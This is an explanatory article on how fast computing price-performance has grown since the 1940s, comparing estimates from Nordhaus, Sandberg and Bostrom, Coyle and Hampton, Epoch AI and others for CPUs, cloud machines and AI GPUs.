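# Why different measures of computing price-performance give similar growth rates, and what drives the trend

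## What is hardware price-performance, and how is its growth measured?

Hardware price-performance is the speed of a computing device divided by its price. A higher figure means that a dollar buys more computing. Price-performance has risen roughly exponentially since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, and studies of very different machines often find that it doubles every one and a half to three years.

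Nearly all of today's computing hardware consists of transistors, tiny electronic switches that process and store data. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's programs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images for games, and AI developers later adopted them because training and running an AI model mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers.

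Recent studies usually give price-performance in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per dollar. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A chip that performs 100 trillion of these operations per second and costs $10,000 has a price-performance of 10 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Older studies tend to use millions of instructions per second (MIPS) instead of FLOP/s.

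### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially. If P(t) is price-performance after t years,

P(t) = P(0) × e^(gt)

where g is the logarithmic growth rate. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

ln P(t) = ln P(0) + gt

which is the equation of a straight line with slope g. This is why researchers plot computing trends on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on such a chart, and an upward bend means that the growth rate is itself rising. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a well-known chart of this kind. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, took its upward curve as a sign of an accelerating rate of innovation.

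Different authors report the slope in different units. The conversions are:

- yearly growth = e^g − 1
- doubling time = ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g
- tenfold time = ln 10 / g, or about 2.303 / g
- doubling time = 0.301 × tenfold time

| Doubling time (years) | Logarithmic growth rate g | Yearly growth | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 100% | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.462 | 59% | 5.0 |
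| 2 | 0.347 | 41% | 6.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.277 | 32% | 8.3 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 26% | 10.0 |

Some authors instead express growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, a study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, reports a rate of 0.122 orders of magnitude per year. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so dividing 0.301 by 0.122 gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

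A pair of chips from Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs, makes a convenient worked example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of the P100, after correction for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times better per dollar (the rounded figures divide to 36). The GB300 came out in 2025, so the gap is about nine years:

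- g = ln 37 / 9 = 3.61 / 9 = 0.40
- yearly growth = e^0.40 − 1, or about 49%
- doubling time = 0.693 / 0.40, or about 1.7 years
- tenfold time = 2.303 / 0.40, or about 5.7 years

Readers can easily confuse g with the yearly percentage. Using 0.49 instead of 0.40 in the doubling-time formula gives 1.4 years instead of 1.7, an error as large as many of the differences between published estimates.

A growth rate estimated from two chips is also unreliable. If the gap between them were eight and a half years instead of nine, the doubling time would fall to about 1.6 years, and choosing different chips could change it more. Most studies therefore fit a line to data from many machines. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) assembled specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They took the logarithm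 of each measure, fitted a straight line against release year by least squares, and converted the slope with the formulas above. Unlike a comparison of two chips, this method also gives a margin of error for the slope. But least squares gives a single slope even when the points follow a curve, so a doubling time alone is not evidence that growth was steady.

### What goes into the figure

Computing price-performance requires choosing a measure of speed, a price and a way of handling inflation. These choices can change the level of price-performance enormously, but they often affect its growth rate much less. A choice that multiplies every figure by the same factor moves the line on the logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope, which represents the growth rate. The slope changes only if that factor grows or shrinks over the years.

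The choice of speed measure can also affect the measured growth rate. Counting instructions per second treats every instruction as the same amount of work, so it misses much of the speed gain in modern Nvidia GPUs, which comes from instructions that each do more. Instruction counts and FLOP/s also gave different growth rates in Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg's 2008 work, which used CPU-based data. Epoch AI lists their doubling times as 1.7 years for MIPS per dollar and 2.3 years for FLOP/s per dollar. A third option is to time machines on a benchmark, which is a standard task or set of tasks. This comes closest to what users care about, but few benchmarks stay in use long enough to cover decades of hardware.

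This scarcity is one reason GPU studies rely on peak performance, the theoretical maximum on a chip's specification sheet. Real workloads seldom reach it. If programs always achieved the same share of the peak, say 40%, their actual performance would grow at the same rate as peak performance. But that share may not be constant. Among the fastest Nvidia data-centre GPUs of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that peak speed in a 16-bit number format doubled every 1.32 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data travel between the chip and its main memory, doubled only every 2.68 years. For programs that spend their time waiting for data, the growth in peak speed overstates the growth in useful speed.

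Number format probably causes the most trouble in recent figures. The format determines how many bits a chip uses to represent each number, which is 16 in FP16, 32 in FP32 and 64 in FP64. Halving the number of bits reduces precision but usually doubles the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that speed across the full set of Nvidia GPUs, without dividing by price, doubled every 1.43 years in FP16, every 1.67 years in FP32 and every 2.05 to 3.79 years in FP64. Nvidia's GPUs had no hardware for FP16 until 2016, so the researchers used FP32 speeds for the earlier chips. Part of the FP16 trend therefore comes from a one-time switch to the shorter format.

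There are two common ways around this. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses a single format, FP32, throughout. The drawback is that AI developers now mostly train in shorter formats, so the figures understate the performance they get per dollar. Epoch AI instead multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the length of its numbers shows no gain. The 200-fold improvement from the P100 to the GB300 is on this adjusted measure, which makes it more impressive than a 200-fold improvement in the raw count of operations.

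Most studies use the purchase price of a chip at or near its launch. As Our World in Data points out, this leaves out electricity, cooling and the building around the chip. A rental price covers those costs and the owner's profit. Using the purchase price gives speed per dollar, while using an hourly rent gives the total number of operations a dollar buys. The two measures grow at the same rate if service lives, running costs and profit margins keep a constant relation to the purchase price, which they may not. For Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, speed per watt has grown faster than speed per dollar, so at steady electricity prices a measure that included the power bill would rise somewhat faster than one based on purchase price alone.

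The measured price also depends on who is paying. Google designs its own AI chips and has mostly kept them for its own data centres and cloud customers, so Epoch AI prices them at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Nvidia's prices include its considerable profit, which is partly why Google's chips look like better value.

Differences in how estimates treat inflation are the easiest to correct for, because adjusting for inflation adds the inflation rate to g whatever the machine. For example, Epoch AI's estimate from AI chip sales since 2023 is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% without the adjustment, or doubling times of about 1.7 and 1.9 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues report unadjusted prices. The choice of price index is less obvious. Our World in Data uses the US Consumer Price Index because there is no index specific to AI, and argues that it captures what else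 the money could have bought.

### Moore's law and Huang's law

Two named "laws" come up constantly in discussions of computing progress, and people often treat both as statements about price-performance. Neither is.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It goes back to Gordon Moore, who in 1965 was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls plotting a handful of Fairchild's devices made since 1959 and finding that the number of components per chip had doubled every year. He extended the line for another decade, from about sixty components to about sixty thousand. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the past growth had come from larger chips and finer components, and the rest had come from reducing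 wasted space on the chip. Moore thought there was little wasted space left, so he expected growth to continue at about half its earlier rate.

Moore's law describes growth in the number of components on a chip, though cost is part of how Moore defined that number. His 1965 projection was for the number of components at which the manufacturing cost per component was lowest, and he later wrote that the law "is really about economics". But a chip with twice as many transistors need not sell for the same price or run twice as fast. For several decades, a regularity called Dennard scaling, under which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, kept transistor counts and speed rising together, which helps to explain why so many people use "Moore's law" for both. The law also covers less than the price-performance record, which includes computers from the 1940s, before chips existed. Flamm,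 in *Measuring Moore's Law*, describes the law as the history of a single manufacturing technology, silicon CMOS, the standard way of making chips.

Huang's law is the claim that GPU performance, especially on AI calculations, improves much faster than Moore's law would imply. It comes from a 2018 speech by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, which is quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. Huang said that GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years on certain molecular simulations, compared with ten times under Moore's law. These figures correspond to doubling times of 1.08 and 1.5 years, so Huang was using a looser version of Moore's law, one about speed. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave another version of Huang's law in 2020, that AI performance doubles every year, according to Shine's *Nvidia predicts doubling of AI performance*.

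Dally has since explained how the performance of a single GPU at running AI models rose about 1,000-fold in a decade, as Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog. Simpler number formats account for a factor of 16, more powerful instructions for 12.5, skipping calculations that barely affect the result for 2, and better manufacturing processes for only 2.5. Without the simpler number formats, the gain would be about 62-fold, a doubling every 1.7 years instead of every year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law on this ground, and also because it rests on a few recent generations of chips.

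Even with the formats held fixed, Huang's law would describe the speed of a single chip, regardless of its price. Chip prices have risen, so from the P100 to the GB300, performance doubled about every 1.2 years, but performance per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years.

### The explanation to be tested

If neither law accounts for the growth of price-performance, the cause may be economic. The best-known source for this explanation is *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an essay by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and followed the growth through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He argued that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, and that a "competitive marketplace" drives the process. Moore described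 the same pressure from inside the industry, where a chip maker that falls behind the leading edge has higher costs and slower products than its rivals.

Put as an argument, the explanation has three steps:

1. Studies that use different machines, tests and price data arrive at similar growth rates, so the trend is a fact about computing and not a product of one method.
2. The growth rate outlived several technologies, so its cause cannot be a property of any one of them, silicon included.
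3. The cause must therefore lie in what stayed the same, namely competing firms that reinvest their gains, spending the revenue from better machines on the research and factories that produce the next ones.

Each step needs to be tested separately. Studies can agree because they share data, or because a wide range of results counts as agreement. Growth can continue through a change of technology but at a different rate, and Kurzweil believed that it had sped up, from a doubling every three years before 1950 to one every year by 2001. Reinvestment is also only one possible explanation for what stayed the same. Manufacturers learn from experience whatever they are making, and computing may offer more room for improvement than other technologies do. It is also unclear whether firms were competing throughout the period, since one of the early machines in Kurzweil's account is a wartime codebreaker,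 which was not built to win customers.

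## How fast has general-purpose computing become cheaper since the 1940s?

From the end of the Second World War to the early 2000s, the price-performance of general-purpose computers doubled about every year and a half in studies that count instructions or similarly simple operations. In the main study that counts floating-point operations, it doubled about every 2.3 years. CPUs have improved much more slowly since about 2005.

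No single speed test works well for both an adding machine and a modern PC. The longest series therefore combines different measures of speed, and its growth rate depends partly on how its author linked them.

### Comparing a clerk with a PC

The longest series is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which gives prices and performance figures for 253 devices, from arithmetic by hand to the PCs of 2006.

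He measures speed relative to a person calculating with pencil and paper. Someone who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them scores one. The VAX 11-780, conventionally rated at one MIPS, scores about 150 million.

Nordhaus built this scale by chaining several measures together. For machines made before about 1944 he mainly used addition time, since almost all commercial machines could only add. Where a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator multiplied by adding repeatedly. To compare these devices with electronic computers he could draw on a formula of Moravec's, which defines computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second:

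computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The first bracket is roughly the number of bits of information involved in each operation. Word length is the number of bits the machine handles as a unit, and log₂(memory) is the number of bits needed to pick out one location in its memory. The second bracket is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Halving both the addition and multiplication times doubles the score, but doubling the memory adds only one bit to the first bracket, which raises a modern computer's score by around 2%.

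The formula is especially useful because its inputs are available for almost every computer since 1940. But it covers only basic machine operations, so it misses much of what modern computers do and any gains from better software.

For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus used an index that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. Knight's index also rises with word length and memory, but it divides by the total time a machine spends on calculation, input and output, so a fast processor that waits for punched cards gets a lower score. Knight also tested how well different machines ran different applications and calibrated the index to the results.

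For recent machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, especially those of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). These measure how long whole programs take to run, including a compiler, a chess program and simulations of fluids. A machine rated on both an older and a newer measure provides a way to convert between them. If it scores 50 on the older measure and 200 on the newer one, multiplying older scores by four puts them on the newer scale.

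Errors at each link could accumulate over a trillionfold improvement, so Nordhaus compared the end of the chain directly with the beginning. His colleague Ray Fair timed a Dell PC, which took 315 seconds to perform a trillion additions and 60 seconds to perform 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, these times make the PC 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as manual calculation, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the chained index. This difference of about 15% would change an annual growth rate measured over 60 years by only about a fifth of a percentage point.

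This check rules out a large error in the chaining, at least for arithmetic. It is a weaker test of whether the index reflects useful performance. It relies on Moravec's formula, which raises the PC's score about tenfold for its longer words and larger memory. Measured by time alone, the PC was about 46 billion times as fast as Nordhaus's pencil-and-paper standard.

Price-performance grew faster on Nordhaus's index than on WorldBench, an independent set of tests run by the magazine *PC World*. From 1992 to 2002, the logarithmic growth rates were 62% and 52% a year, equivalent to doubling times of 1.1 and 1.3 years. The two series used different machines, so differences between the tests may not explain the whole gap.

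### From speed to cost

Nordhaus estimated what a machine costs to use, rather than dividing its speed by its purchase price. He assumed a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added an estimate of operating costs. A $10,000 machine would therefore cost $1,000 a year in interest and $1,000 in depreciation, or $1 per hour of use before operating costs. He then divided the hourly cost by the machine's speed to get the cost of a computation.

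The assumptions are crude. For example, many PCs lose value much faster than 10% a year. But Nordhaus applied the same rules to every machine, so mistakes mostly affect the level of the series and not its slope. Even if mistakes halved the apparent cost of computing in 2006 and didn't affect the 1945 figure, the growth rate would be too high by only about one percentage point.

Nordhaus found that the amount of computation a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, rose about 7.1 trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. Wages rose faster than prices, so an hour's pay bought about 73 trillion times as much computation in 2006 as in 1850.

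Nearly all of this improvement came after 1945, when price-performance grew by an average of 45% a year. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, so this is g = 0.45, or 57% yearly growth, with a doubling every 1.5 years and a tenfold gain every 5.1 years. At that rate, computation per dollar would have risen about 830 billion-fold from 1945 to 2006, which implies a gain of less than tenfold over the century before. Nordhaus also reports that, relative to wages, the price of computing fell by 47% a year in the six decades after the war, compared with 6% a year for electricity in the half-century after its introduction.

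A different figure in circulation, growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, comes from an earlier draft of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001). The 55% appears to be an ordinary yearly percentage. If so, g is 0.44 and the two versions almost agree.

The early data are the weakest part of the series. Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Even the speed of an abacus is uncertain. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese champion with an abacus averaged 75 seconds on additions that took the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator 120 seconds. This result implies that an abacus was about four and a half times as fast as pencil and paper, but Japanese licensing examinations suggest that someone with the lowest grade of licence was only about 10% faster. Estimates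 for other early machines differ by up to a factor of three, but an error of that size in 1945 would change the average growth rate since then by less than two percentage points.

A subtler problem is that the price of a computer covers more than computation. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The rest paid for the hard drive, case, software and other extras. Nordhaus included the cost of these extras but left what they did out of his measure of performance. He estimated that if computation made up all of a computer's cost in 1965 but only a quarter in 2005, excluding the extras would raise the growth rate from 45% to 48%. *How has the price of a computer changed over time?*, a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code, objects that measures like this ignore storage and input-output, which account for most of the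 cost of some systems.

Nordhaus also thought that his index understated progress because the tasks had changed. No machine of 1900 could have run a modern benchmark at any price, so an index based on today's tasks would have shown faster progress. These biases all suggest that 45% is too low, although the comparison with WorldBench suggests the opposite for the 1990s.

### Instructions and floating-point operations

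Other researchers have avoided the long chain by starting with electronic computers and using one unit throughout. Sandberg and Bostrom did this in a 2008 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to know when computers would be powerful enough to emulate a human brain. They used computer prices and speeds compiled by John McCallum and converted the prices to 2007 dollars.

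MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9), while FLOP/s per dollar took 7.7 years to do so (6.5 to 9.2). These rates correspond to the doubling times of 1.7 and 2.3 years given earlier. Both trends are slower than Nordhaus's, though the MIPS trend is only slightly slower. The FLOP/s figures come from LINPACK, a benchmark that solves large systems of linear equations.

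Sandberg and Bostrom tested whether the units explain the difference. Among machines with both ratings, FLOP/s grew in proportion to MIPS raised to the power 0.89, so a computer with ten times the MIPS had about 7.8 times the FLOP/s. If that relationship held throughout, a tenfold gain in MIPS per dollar every 5.6 years would mean a tenfold gain in FLOP/s per dollar every 5.6 / 0.89 = 6.3 years. The difference in units therefore accounts for only a third of the gap between 5.6 and 7.7 years.

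The rest of the difference may come from the choice of machines. Fewer computers have LINPACK results, so the FLOP/s trend is based on a smaller and noisier sample. The type of computer also matters because expensive machines delivered fewer FLOP/s per MIPS than cheap ones. Statistical error could also contribute, since the slow end of the MIPS interval, 5.9 years, converts to 6.6 years, which is just inside the FLOP/s interval.

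Sandberg and Bostrom considered whether floating-point performance appeared to lag behind instruction counts because of early computers, which needed one or more instructions for each numerical operation, whereas later ones could perform several operations at once. But when they fitted the relationship between the two measures separately to five-year periods between 1970 and 2000, the more reliable exponents were all close to 1, and they found little support for a long-term rise in the exponent.

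Memory is another likely cause. LINPACK times a running program, so any delay in fetching data lowers the score. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, which go back only to the late 1980s for this measure, the time to reach data in memory fell tenfold every 18.9 years. Processors improved much faster. An instruction count may include little of this delay, depending on how the manufacturer or tester obtained it.

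Neither trend was perfectly steady. In 20-year windows, a tenfold gain in MIPS per dollar took from about 3.5 to 8.7 years, and progress was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that this was when manufacturers began selling cheap home computers with weak processors. If so, some of the slowdown reflects a change in what people bought. Within price classes, a tenfold gain took from 4.3 to 7.1 years, and the cheapest computers improved fastest.

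Supercomputer speed has grown faster than any of these rates, but speed alone doesn't measure price-performance. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the machines on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers became ten times as fast every 3.7 years from 1993 to 2008. They attribute the faster growth to the rising number of processors in each machine, which buyers have to pay for. Nordhaus estimated that an IBM supercomputer listed at $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell PC in 2004.

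A third long-run estimate uses MIPS again. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) extended a series by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee with figures from computer hardware websites and adjusted it for inflation. They concluded that growth was still exponential but gave no rate.

The usual figure, a tenfold gain in price-performance about every five years, comes from *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts. The group found a rise of 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years, which is a tenfold gain every 5.2 years or a doubling every 1.6 years. The calculation uses only the two ends of the series, so it is sensitive to which machines are there. If the total rise were one order of magnitude smaller, the tenfold time would be 5.6 years, the same as Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate.

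Much of Koh and Magee's data, and therefore much of this series, comes from Moravec. In a 1998 essay, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he reported a millionfold gain in computation at a given cost between 1940 and 1980, a doubling every two years. He thought the doubling time then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

### The slowdown since 2005

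The acceleration did not continue for CPUs, as Moravec had expected it would. The most detailed evidence comes from *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, in which Coyle and Hampton (2023) set out to extend Nordhaus's series. They matched SPEC results to the inflation-adjusted prices of individual processors from 2000 to 2022, which they took from websites that track hardware. To link the 2000, 2006 and 2017 versions of the benchmark, they used machines that SPEC members had tested on more than one version.

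SPEC publishes separate scores for integer and floating-point programs. For each type, a "speed" score gives the time for a single task and a "rate" score gives the amount of work done when many tasks run at once. The difference between speed and rate scores became important after about 2004, when engineers could no longer raise the clock speed of processors at the old pace without overheating them, so manufacturers added more cores instead. A core is a part of the chip that can run a program on its own, so extra cores help most when there are many tasks to run.

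Coyle and Hampton fitted a trend for each score and allowed its slope to change in 2005 and 2015. They give their rates in base-ten logarithms, so their average of 19.5% a year for 2000 to 2005 looks far below Nordhaus's 45%. It is in fact the same rate, a doubling every 1.5 years. Converted to doubling times in years, their results are:

| SPEC score | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
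| Integer, many tasks | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Integer, single task | 2.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Floating-point, many tasks | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Floating-point, single task | 1.9 | 3.6 | no doubling (fell 13% a year) |
| Average growth rate of the four | 1.5 | 3.4 | 21 |

The 21-year doubling time in the last period is probably too pessimistic. It depends heavily on the fall in single-task floating-point performance per dollar, which Coyle and Hampton think may partly reflect growing demand for this kind of computing and the pandemic chip shortages. Without that score, the average doubling time is about eight years. Many of the SPEC results also come from high-end servers, so ordinary PCs may have improved at a different rate. But the slowdown appears in every row of the table, and it is clear in both of the scores that rise most with extra cores.

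The timing of the slowdown is less certain. The working paper's abstract puts its start in the mid-2010s, and the abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing*, puts it in 2010. But in the working paper's regressions, growth was already significantly slower after 2005 on three of the four scores. Coyle and Hampton chose the years in which the slope could change, so their method cannot identify when the slowdown began.

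These results are hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser and Rieber's data for the same years. From that data, AI Impacts read a rise in MIPS per dollar of about 3,000-fold (3.5 orders of magnitude) between 2000 and 2014, while Coyle and Hampton's fastest-growing scores imply a gain of less than 200-fold. Some of the gap could come from comparing whole computers with individual processors, but Coyle and Hampton's series deserves more weight. It has between 204 and 299 observations for each score and is based on timing complete programs, whereas AI Impacts noticed that the MIPS series looked odd in its last few years. AI Impacts also found that the cheapest hardware available between about 2011 and 2017 was improving at a rate of only tenfold every 10 to 16 years, a doubling every 3.0 to 4.8 years.

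Many businesses now rent processors from cloud providers at an hourly price, which buyers can compare with performance. Coyle and Hampton tracked the cost of two popular types of virtual machine from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider. Hampton (2023) reports in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* that the performance-adjusted price fell by more than 90% in about a decade, which means price-performance doubled at least every three years. But the steepest fall came around late 2013, when new firms entered the UK market, and progress has been slower since the mid-2010s.

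More recent data confirm this. In *Cloudspecs*, Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis (2026) ran the same tests on successive generations of AWS machines released between 2015 and 2025. On SPEC's integer programs, performance per dollar rose about threefold in ten years, a doubling every 6.3 years. Without Graviton, the processors Amazon designs itself, the gain would have been closer to twofold. Two database tests showed gains of 2 to 2.5 times. A doubling every two years would have produced a 32-fold gain over the same decade.

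The comparison probably understates the historical improvement a little. Steinert and colleagues used October 2025 prices for every generation, which leaves out inflation and any price cuts AWS made on its older machines before 2018. These omissions are unlikely to account for more than a small part of the gap between threefold and 32-fold.

Most of the slowdown seems to come from the processors themselves, rather than from AWS and other cloud providers keeping the savings from better processors as profit. Steinert and colleagues used list prices and published specifications to examine server processors from AMD, one of the two main makers of conventional server CPUs. They estimated that performance per dollar rose by a factor of only 1.7 between 2017 and 2025, a rate of doubling about every ten years. Large customers often pay less than the list price, so this does not settle what AWS paid.

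Whether computing as a whole has slowed this much depends on how much of the work has moved to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no direct data on this, so they combined CPU and GPU prices using three assumptions about the GPU share. If GPUs made up only 5% of the index by 2022, the doubling time for price-performance from 2015 to 2022 was 16 years, not much better than for CPUs alone. With weights based on the Top500 supercomputers, which gave GPUs a 45% share by 2022, it was 5.1 years. If the GPU share grew by 30% a year to reach 50%, it was 3.6 years.

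## How fast are graphics processors and AI chips improving per dollar?

The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of AI chip sales. Between 2023 and 2025, the performance customers got per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Studies that cover longer periods and more kinds of GPU mostly find slower growth, with doubling times of two to three years. Much of the difference comes from which chips a study includes and which number format it uses.

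### AI chips weighted by sales

Most studies count each chip model once, however many units it sold. Epoch AI instead gave each chip a weight based on how much customers spent on it. The analysis covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. For each quarter, it divides the total performance sold by the total amount spent:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units of chip i sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip i × units of chip i sold)

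In the first quarter of 2025, customers spent $8.7 billion on Nvidia's H100 and H200 and $19.8 billion on the newer GB200. Performance is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. Taking the H100's performance per dollar at the end of 2025 as 1, the older chips scored 0.98 and the GB200 scored 1.73. The simple average of the two scores is 1.36, but the average weighted by spending is 1.50 because most of the money went to the GB200.

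Across all 24 chips, the average rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to about 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. A line fitted to the 12 quarters gives the 49% annual growth rate, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, or doubling times of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years. The fitted line is steeper because growth was slow at both ends of the period and fast in between.

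Growth is uneven because an individual chip's performance per dollar changes little once it is on sale, so the average rises mainly when customers switch to a better chip. From mid-2023 to the third quarter of 2024, the H100 and H200 accounted for about 70% to 86% of spending. Epoch AI put the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $28,000 in 2024. Nvidia was also selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for export to China, which delivered about a third as much performance per dollar and accounted for about a tenth of spending for most of 2024. As a result, average performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024.

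Spending then shifted to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The GB200 and GB300 went from zero to 47% of spending within two quarters and reached 79% by the end of 2025. The GB200 offered about 1.8 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB300 about 2.3 times, so average performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year.

The 49% figure therefore describes little more than one change of generation, and the estimate would have been very different if the data had stopped in mid-2024. Its confidence interval does not fully reflect this, because resampling cannot show when the next generation will arrive or how good it will be. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives 49% as the current rate.

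Multiplying by the number of bits also may not fully remove the benefit of shorter formats, because halving the length of numbers can more than double a chip's speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the peak speed of Nvidia's B300, the GPU used in the GB300, was about 3.1 times as high in a 4-bit format as in an 8-bit format. The chip's score is therefore about 55% higher in the 4-bit format, although that format is useful only for work that tolerates such low precision.

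Google's and Amazon's chips score much higher than Nvidia's on value for money in this data, but their prices are measured differently. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9 and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.4, compared with 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300. Nvidia's prices include its own profit, while Epoch AI priced Google's and Amazon's chips at the estimated cost of getting them from manufacturing partners. That cost includes the partners' profit but not any markup Google or Amazon would charge an outside buyer.

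This difference has had little effect on the growth rate so far, because Nvidia accounted for most of the spending throughout. Repeating the fit with only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately gives growth of about 48% a year. The effect could become larger as Google's share grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of TPUs shipped by Broadcom, one of Google's manufacturing partners, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If buyers had moved a tenth of their spending in late 2025 from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, the measured average would have risen by about 15% without any chip getting better or cheaper.

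### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2007

A longer record avoids the dependence on a single generation. Among the 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, speed doubled every 1.43 years in FP16 and every 1.67 years in FP32. But release prices also rose, doubling every 5.03 years. Price-performance is speed divided by price, so

ln (price-performance) = ln (speed) − ln (price)

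and its growth rate is the growth rate of speed minus the growth rate of price. Converting the doubling times to logarithmic growth rates gives:

- FP16: 0.485 − 0.138 = 0.347, a doubling every 2.0 years
- FP32: 0.415 − 0.138 = 0.277, a doubling every 2.5 years

The subtraction must use logarithmic rates, because subtracting the yearly percentages for FP16 (62.3% and 14.8%) would give 47.5% and a doubling time of 1.8 years, which is too short.

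These two results are calculated from the published rates, and the method is exact only if the speeds and prices come from the same GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues had speeds for all 102 GPUs but prices for only 68, because Nvidia typically doesn't announce an official retail price for its high-end models and large customers negotiate their own. The researchers also fitted a trend directly to speed per dollar for those 68 GPUs. They found growth of 40.8% a year in FP16 and 31.3% in FP32, which again gives doubling times of about 2.0 and 2.5 years, so the mismatch between the samples makes almost no difference.

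Inflation matters slightly more, because these prices are in the dollars of each GPU's release year. If consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year over the period, the inflation-adjusted doubling times would be about 1.9 years in FP16 and 2.3 years in FP32.

The same study shows how much the result depends on which part of a GPU's performance the buyer needs:

| Measure | Doubling time (years) | Doubling time per dollar (years) |
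|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| FP16 speed with sparsity | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| FP32 speed | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| FP32 speed with sparsity | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| FP64 speed, GPUs with few FP64 units | 3.8 | 14.4 |
| Memory capacity | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 | 9.2 |

Sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications by zero, doubles a chip's peak speed, but only if at least two of every four numbers are zero, so many programs cannot use it. FP64 speed has grown slowly because Nvidia chose to give most of the space on some chips to other work. FP64 matters for scientific simulations, but AI rarely needs that much precision.

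Memory bandwidth is the most important exception. For a program that spends all its time waiting for data from memory, an Nvidia GPU's useful performance per dollar doubled only about every nine years, or about every seven after adjusting for inflation. For most programs, the rate of improvement falls between this and the trend in peak speed.

Speed gains in expensive GPUs can also overstate progress per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues examined 18 GPUs, the fastest released each year for which they could find a price. FP16 speed doubled every 1.32 years in this group, faster than among data-centre GPUs in general. But prices doubled every 3.39 years, so speed per dollar doubled about every 2.2 years, slightly slower than in the full sample.

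### Wider samples of GPUs

GPU prices overall have risen much more slowly. In Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, FP32 speed doubled every 2.31 years and speed per dollar every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). The small gap implies that prices rose by only about 2% a year.

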